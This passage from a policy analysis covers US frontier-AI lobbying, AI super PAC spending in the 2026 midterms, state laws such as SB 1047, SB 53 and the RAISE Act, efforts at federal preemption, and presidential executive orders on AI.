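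Nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic lobby on concerns AI, though not always frontier safety. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's subjects included chip exports, children's safety and who pays for data centres' electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of frontier models and protection from antitrust law when companies share information. That protection matters for closure because it would make it easier for rivals to settle things among themselves. The companies also share some lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 people lobbying for the six companies in the second quarter of 2026, 31 of them at firms that represented at least two of the six.

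### How many organisations lobby on AI

OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money, counts organisations whose reports mention AI. Its 2022 figure here is calculated from the growth rate in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, and its 2025 figure comes from an analysis that Truthout republished as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. The lobbyist columns come from Tanglis and O'Grady.

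| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | Lobbyists working on AI issues (Public Citizen) | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 160 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 458 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 | 26% |

Tanglis and O'Grady counted more than 1,000 organisations in 2025, rather than 774, because they also searched for data centres and autonomous vehicles. Their count still misses data-centre lobbying that filers describe as "energy infrastructure". It also overstates the number of specialists, since a lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year counts the same as one who works only on AI.

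Judged only by the number of lobbyists, AI lobbying looks like an open issue network. Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association each hired about as many AI lobbyists as Nvidia, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list of the biggest hirers, which stops at organisations with 28 lobbyists. Most of the biggest hirers are probably interested in how AI rules would affect hospitals, films or shops, and have little to say about testing frontier models. The network is open mainly to business. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the hiring, and advocacy groups, unions and universities for the rest.

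There is some evidence that the lobbying slowed federal regulation of AI. The 2024 ABC story says that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's quiet campaign to educate Congress a success because no bill to regulate AI was moving. Tanglis and O'Grady go further, claiming that the surge in lobbying has effectively throttled federal regulation. Neither source compares AI with subjects that drew little lobbying, and Congress often fails to act on those too.

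POGO says companies' positions on regulation vary, and Anthropic, which supports some regulation, has outspent OpenAI on lobbying in every quarter of 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The lobbying fits that description poorly, and the election spending fits it even less well.

### The super PACs and what they want

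A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large one devoted to AI, started in August 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The super PAC wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. According to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

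Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent some of it to defeat politicians who opposed the industry, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. A committee like this can also affect politicians it never spends money on, if they see what happened to others.

Public First began a few months later as a counterweight and supports candidates who want stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it pay for elections. The condition limits the use of Anthropic's money, but money for education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

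Two smaller groups joined in. Innovation Council Action shares Leading the Future's aims, and Guardrails Alliance opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. Meta set up its own committees to help industry-friendly state candidates, one for California in August 2025 and the American Technology Excellence Project that September. Because Meta's committees focus on state offices, the counts of congressional spending below mostly exclude them.

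### Why the spending totals differ

Americans elected a new House and a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026. Each figure below depends on who compiled it, the cutoff date they used, and what they included.

| Counter | Cut-off | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | 29 October | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| TechCrunch | Days after the election | Leading the Future, primaries only | $27.4 million |
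| Tech Influence Watch | 5 November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | Days after the election | Leading the Future, whole campaign | At least $54 million |
| Public First itself | Days after the election | Public First, whole campaign | More than $63 million |

TechCrunch's figure appears in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Stan's source is Tech Influence Watch, a tracker by the writer Molly White. The last two figures come from a syndicated news story carried by NDTV Profit.

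The two whole-campaign figures add up to $117 million, $38 million more than Tech Influence Watch found. State races explain a little of the difference, since Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Public First reported its own figure, which may include issue advertising, staff costs and transfers to other committees. A tally of spending for and against named candidates would leave these out. The primary figures are more consistent. If Sledge and TechCrunch counted in the same way, Public First spent about $23 million in the primaries, so the two sides spent fairly similar amounts.

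Pledges also differ from money received. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, but some of that money never arrived, and the group ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

### The Bores primary

The networks' biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary in effect chooses the representative. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to elect him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which is 42 per cent of what they spent in all the primaries he examined.

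Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a legislator who had written a state law its donors disliked, and others considering similar laws could see that they might face the same opposition. But the side supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much and lost, which weakens the case that advertising decided the race. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money did not put an opponent of regulation in Congress. It's hard to know whether Bores would have won without the advertising against him, or would have done much worse without the advertising for him.

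After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, about three times what the committee had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. The race also drew more AI safety supporters into politics. A closed group usually avoids such attention, which in this case came from an AI company's own staff as well as from outsiders.

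### The general election

Both networks then became much less active. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Stan cites a WIRED estimate that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The spending on that race alone is about 6 per cent of Tech Influence Watch's total, so either much of the money came after Sledge's cut-off or he had classed South Carolina as safe.

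NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still uncalled, and that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both of whom wrote state AI laws.

These rates, 85 and 59 per cent, are better evidence of which candidates each group picked than of what its money did. A committee that gives to forty candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning, and to eight who each have a 25 per cent chance, should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. A group can therefore look powerful by supporting likely winners. Public First backed fewer candidates, some of them in hard races, such as Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary. Party also mattered, since Democrats won both chambers and most of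 the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost.

Winners also don't always do what their supporters hoped. Donalds came out for state AI regulation after Leading the Future had advertised for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. A better test of influence would compare how supported and unsupported members of the same party vote on AI bills, but the new Congress had not yet voted on any when these counts appeared. Even that test would miss bills that members never introduce because they fear a campaign like the one against Bores.

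### A show of strength, or a sign that quiet control failed

One reading is that this spending shows the strength of a closed group. Much of the money comes from a few people whom the White House and Congress already consult. Andreessen sits on the president's science council, and Brockman's company is in nearly every important meeting. Their advantage is greatest when they want to stop legislation, because a federal law needs both chambers and normally the president's signature. Access to a few well-placed members can be enough to block or weaken a bill. On this view, Leading the Future didn't need to win close races, because giving money to people in safe seats was a sensible way to buy goodwill from members who will be there for years.

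The spending can also be read as evidence against a closed circle. Schattschneider argued that the losers of a private conflict try to widen it. Companies that could settle AI policy in private meetings would have little reason to pay for television advertising, which invites voters to form an opinion, and even less reason to pay for it against each other. Cairney's closed groups keep their disagreements private, whereas the chief executive of one leading AI company and the president of another helped to fund opposing campaigns in the same Manhattan primary. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

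Lobbying fits the first reading better, because it is private, growing and mostly paid for by business. Election spending fits the second better, with the large qualification that both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry, as NDTV Profit notes. Voters in New York's 12th district heard from two groups of wealthy AI insiders who disagreed about regulation, which is more open than a private dinner but still leaves out most people with a stake. The dispute still gave outsiders an opening. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million on campaigns against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, who both lost, and $300,000 to help Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. Exit polls showed that AI was unpopular enough by election day that Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expected members of Congress to fear voters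 more than pro-AI money.

After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told supporters of regulation that no AI law could pass without sixty votes in the Senate. That threshold can help his donors block federal regulation, but they would ordinarily need sixty votes too for a federal statute overriding state laws.

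## State AI laws and the attempt to override them from Washington

The federal statute that Leading the Future's donors want would override laws that states passed while Congress was holding hearings. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only a few concern frontier AI, but AI companies sell the same models in every state, so one large state's rules can become a national standard in practice. California nearly set such a standard in 2024.

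### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did the same. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, at a cost above $100 million. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, said no such model was yet public.

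Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions for trade secrets. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, and it could not punish employees who reported dangers.

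The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

The bill had already changed a good deal since the spring, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed an early version.

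| | March 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Developer must be able to rule out hazardous abilities, with a margin for safety | Developer must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 calculations | Above 10^26 calculations and $100 million |
| State body | A Frontier Model Division in the technology department | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the AI industry |
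| False statements to the state | Penalty for perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Pricing | Cloud companies and developers must not discriminate on price | Nothing on prices |

Bustamante reports in the European media-law newsletter IRIS that Wiener made the main amendments in August in response to industry advice. Anthropic had written in July that it would support the bill only with changes, and after the amendments Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government and that the bill would push engineers out of California. Meta objected that developers who publish their models' weights would be liable for what other people did with them. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic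 and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

The committee's March 2024 list of the bill's supporters has 41 names, including the three sponsoring groups. Most are AI safety organisations, student groups, small AI firms and investors. Only one is a labour body, the state's ironworkers' council, and only one is a general political group, a branch of the progressive network Indivisible. The opponents were nine trade associations. At that stage the bill had brought a debate among people who already worked on AI into the legislature, but few others had joined it. More people joined in September, when the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred film and television figures urged Newsom to sign, as did over a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies.

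The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill asked for anything new. Wiener told the committee that its duties followed the best practices of leading developers, and ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he said it wrote into law commitments large AI companies had already made. But the companies lobbied intensely against it (Brice 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Promising to test a model is much less risky for a company when nobody can sue it for breaking the promise. Chamber of Progress, an industry-funded group, objected on different grounds, arguing that the bill would entrench the largest developers because it treated models built on theirs more leniently than new rivals.

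The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He called it well-intentioned but objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even basic functions of large models (quoted in Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). His objection is close to IBM's argument in the US Senate in 2023 for regulating uses of AI instead of the technology. In his veto message, he also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California (California Governor's Office, 2024). The bill's sponsors cited the same figure to argue that the veto set back responsible AI everywhere (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

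The companies that opposed SB 1047 failed to stop it in either chamber of California's legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It is hard to tell whether they persuaded him, because prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy specialists, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, what California should do. Their June 2025 report put transparency first. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had begun in January 2025 with only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements to publish safety information and, from 2030, to undergo independent audits, but the Legislature dropped the audits before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

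In June 2025, the New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote. Like SB 1047, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments became law in March 2026.

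| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
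| Highest penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training cost | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under both surviving laws, the main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. New York also created an office in its financial regulator to oversee them. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, neither law lets regulators halt a release or requires a particular level of protection. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, but a company that sees such a risk only has to report what it is doing about it.

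The companies' positions shifted as the duties became lighter. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August it had written to Newsom asking that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. After he signed, OpenAI welcomed the law as a step towards matching federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised the RAISE Act as too broad when it passed. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of the version Hochul agreed to sign, while asking for a federal law.

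It is hard to show that the companies wrote these laws. The laws kept their publication duties, whistleblower protection and fines while industry associations were still lobbying against any state rules. The companies also disagreed with each other. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, campaigned against Bores even though OpenAI had welcomed his law. Opponents were most effective with the governors. Wide majorities in the California and New York legislatures voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor removed the ban in each state, by veto in California and by negotiation in New York.

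### The next round of state bills

In 2026 the debate turned to who should check the companies' claims. Two California bills from 2025 had already addressed this. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Companies could have gained a good deal from SB 813's legal protection, while AB 1405 would only have burdened careless auditors. Illinois considered its own frontier AI bill, SB 315. Utah also considered one, and the White House intervened there.

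Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, is a former sales manager at Google. His bill used the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and, if they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that children might use, publish a child protection plan too. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there.

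No frontier company had to appear in public for this to happen, and a letter from a Republican White House probably influenced Utah's Republican senators more than a company's letter would have. The episode did Fiefia little harm at home, where he beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he plans to bring the bill back, and that Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to stop companies from choosing and paying friendly auditors.

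Outside frontier AI, industry lost more often. Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. CCIA opposed it at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto in May, warning of fragmented rules, but he signed it.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject, usually with a federal rule to replace the state ones. The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a large budget bill that barred states from enforcing most of them for ten years, with almost nothing to replace them. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual sixty votes, but they can contain only measures that affect federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funds.

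Opposition to the ban was much broader than the 41 supporters of SB 1047. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Unions, children's safety groups and parents who blamed chatbots or social media for harm to their children also opposed it. Musicians had a particular reason to care, because a 2024 Tennessee law protects performers' voices from AI imitation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, then withdrew her support within about a day. She proposed deleting the whole provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

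Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision once the compromise had collapsed, and many of the senators who voted with him would accept some kind of override. Still, the vote shows that a proposal backed by the White House, House leaders and much of the industry could fail once people outside AI policy understood it. It is the closest example in AI of the widening conflict Schattschneider described. Governors were defending their own powers, attorneys general their lawsuits, and musicians their voices, and few of them needed a view on how to test a frontier model.

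There is also reason for caution about what the vote means for frontier AI, because the coalition formed in response to a ban that covered everything. An override limited to frontier safety, leaving child protection and performers' rights alone, would give most of its members much less reason to object. Supporters of an override learned this too, and later proposals were narrower.

### An executive order and the courts

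After a second attempt, through the yearly defence bill, also failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's main tools. The order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to the money left over in a federal broadband programme after networks were built. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to explain when its powers override state AI laws.

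An executive order cannot cancel a state law. It can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them, but the Constitution gives priority to federal statutes and the rules they authorise, and Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days of the order. The order put pressure on states while Congress did nothing, and that pressure did not depend on winning in court.

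Colorado is the best example. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notifying the people affected. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and EPIC said it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits made the original law harder to keep, but they were not the only reason for the change. Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original, and the legislature had already delayed it.

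On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme of regulation. Implied preemption is an established doctrine under which a state law gives way if nobody could obey both it and federal law, or if it gets in the way of what Congress intended. Applying it here is a stretch because Congress has not legislated on the subject. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had repealed the law at the centre of the proposal before the vote, which made it an odd target.

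Minnesota bans services that let users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI, whose Grok chatbot had produced such images, sued on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in its support. According to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*, the department argued that the law also covers conduct that federal law allows. xAI's lawyers said the state would punish the company for letting users alter pictures of themselves. The state answered that tens of thousands of users were creating these images despite xAI's terms of service. A judge had refused an emergency order against the law, and Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August that a federal court was considering a longer injunction.

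At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute. An attorney general's memorandum of 13 October merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body mainly prosecutes criminals and foreign states that misuse AI, but it also handles the department's civil lawsuits on AI, so it can still sue states.

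### From a freeze to a floor

The White House also asked Congress for a statute setting a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its legislative framework of 20 March 2026. CCIA welcomed the framework, EPIC called it "light on protection", and Just Security described it as an attempt to stop states from regulating frontier development while discouraging Congress from regulating it.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had attacked the ten-year ban a year earlier, gave the first detailed answer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required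 twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. States would have given up some authority over AI in exchange for federal duties that no state had managed to pass. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court.

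The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, child protections, rules for their own purchasing, and rules for companies and people who use AI. These exemptions cover most of what the 2025 coalition cared about. But the bill would bar states from passing new laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and HB 286, because disclosure and incident reports are the core of all three.

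Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the federal oversight the bill would create in return, which goes further than anything a state has enacted. Developers would face independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, regulators would have had to ask a court for such an order.

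On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan revised the trade with an outline that turns Section 9(b) into "floor preemption". A floor overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas a ceiling stops states from going further than federal law. It will not always be clear which law is stricter. A state might require faster incident reports but fewer details, and someone would have to decide whether its law protects people more. A floor also removes most of the benefit of preemption for companies that want one set of rules, because any state could still go further.

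Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build its own successors. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. At an event on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. The states may act first, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and took the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

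### Who gained entry, and what they got

On one reading, this history is the strongest evidence against a closed subsystem. State legislatures gave safety groups a venue after Congress had done little, and the fight over the moratorium drew in governors, attorneys general, unions, parents and musicians whom no AI company or testing institute had invited. Wiener, now elected to the House, wants national safety requirements with independently verified standards and fines. The industry has also failed to get what it wanted most, a federal override of state AI laws. Its allies tried a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a draft statute in eighteen months, but Congress had not overridden any state AI law by December 2026.

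On the other reading, outsiders gained a role in governing frontier AI, but the companies kept control of the part that mattered to them. The surviving frontier laws mostly require the kind of safety policy that the leading companies already had. They even let a company weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the change. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to slow down even if others did not is the kind of change these laws leave to the company.

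Both readings are partly right, because they describe different issues. Outsiders have won victories on images, voices, children and the right of states to make law at all. On frontier safety, the people who shaped the bills were mostly specialists, and the provisions that would have constrained a company against its will, such as the ban on unreasonably risky releases, did not become law. Still, the laws that did pass do more than codify existing practice. Breaking a published policy can now lead to a fine, and an employee who reports a breach has legal protection. These differences seem to matter to the companies, since Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had much less reason to fight SB 1047 if it had merely repeated what they were already doing.

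## Executive orders and their reversal

Federal policy on frontier AI rests mostly on executive orders, in which a president tells agencies how to use powers they already have. The next president can cancel these orders by signing another. A state law such as California's SB 53 stays in force until the legislature repeals it, Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Nuclear power policy also rested on a statute, and the agency that Congress created in 1946 lasted until 1974. Under a policy monopoly, policy should change in small steps over many years, so the orders issued since 2023 are a fair test of whether frontier AI has had one.

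### Biden's order and the reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its most demanding part used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Under section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Secretary had to require reports from every company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten national security. Each company had to describe its training activities and how it protected them, say who held the model's weights, and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to cover the dangers of biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence events, and a model copying itself.

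The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory do 10^20 calculations a second had to report their location and computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 calculations in just under twelve days. Officials would therefore have known where in the country a company could train a reportable model quickly, but section 4.2 did not let them stop a training run or a release.

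Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that the administration was preparing a survey to collect this information, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). That September her department proposed a permanent rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions. The department invited public comments, which gave outsiders a formal chance to object or ask for more.

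### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The reporting duty and the proposed rule stopped the same day, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. A finished rule would have lasted longer, because an agency normally has to invite comments again before repealing one.

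Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and it doesn't mention testing models. Trump told three advisers, including David Sacks, his adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order did not close the US AI Safety Institute or end its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

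The administration also dropped Biden's last export rule. It limited sales of AI chips to most countries and, for the first time, restricted exports of the weights of the most capable models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule days before it was due to take effect, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation", according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Thirteen months later, the department used export law against an American AI model.

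### A new name for the testing institute

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He gave CAISI the new jobs of comparing American systems with those of rival countries, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

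Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The testing continued, as MacKenzie's account suggests, but the purpose changed much as Carvao described. CAISI now had to test American models and also defend their makers abroad, a double role that resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's, though the conflict is milder because CAISI does not regulate.

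### Order 14409

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says he pulled a draft order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese rivals. The draft would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The version he signed on 2 June, Order 14409, cut this to 30 days.

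*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", rather than before its public release. The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent, among other bodies, but the text doesn't mention CAISI.

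Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) reads this as a ban on such a requirement, but the wording only prevents officials from using this section as the legal basis for one. Section 5 adds that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court and leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. Those include the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

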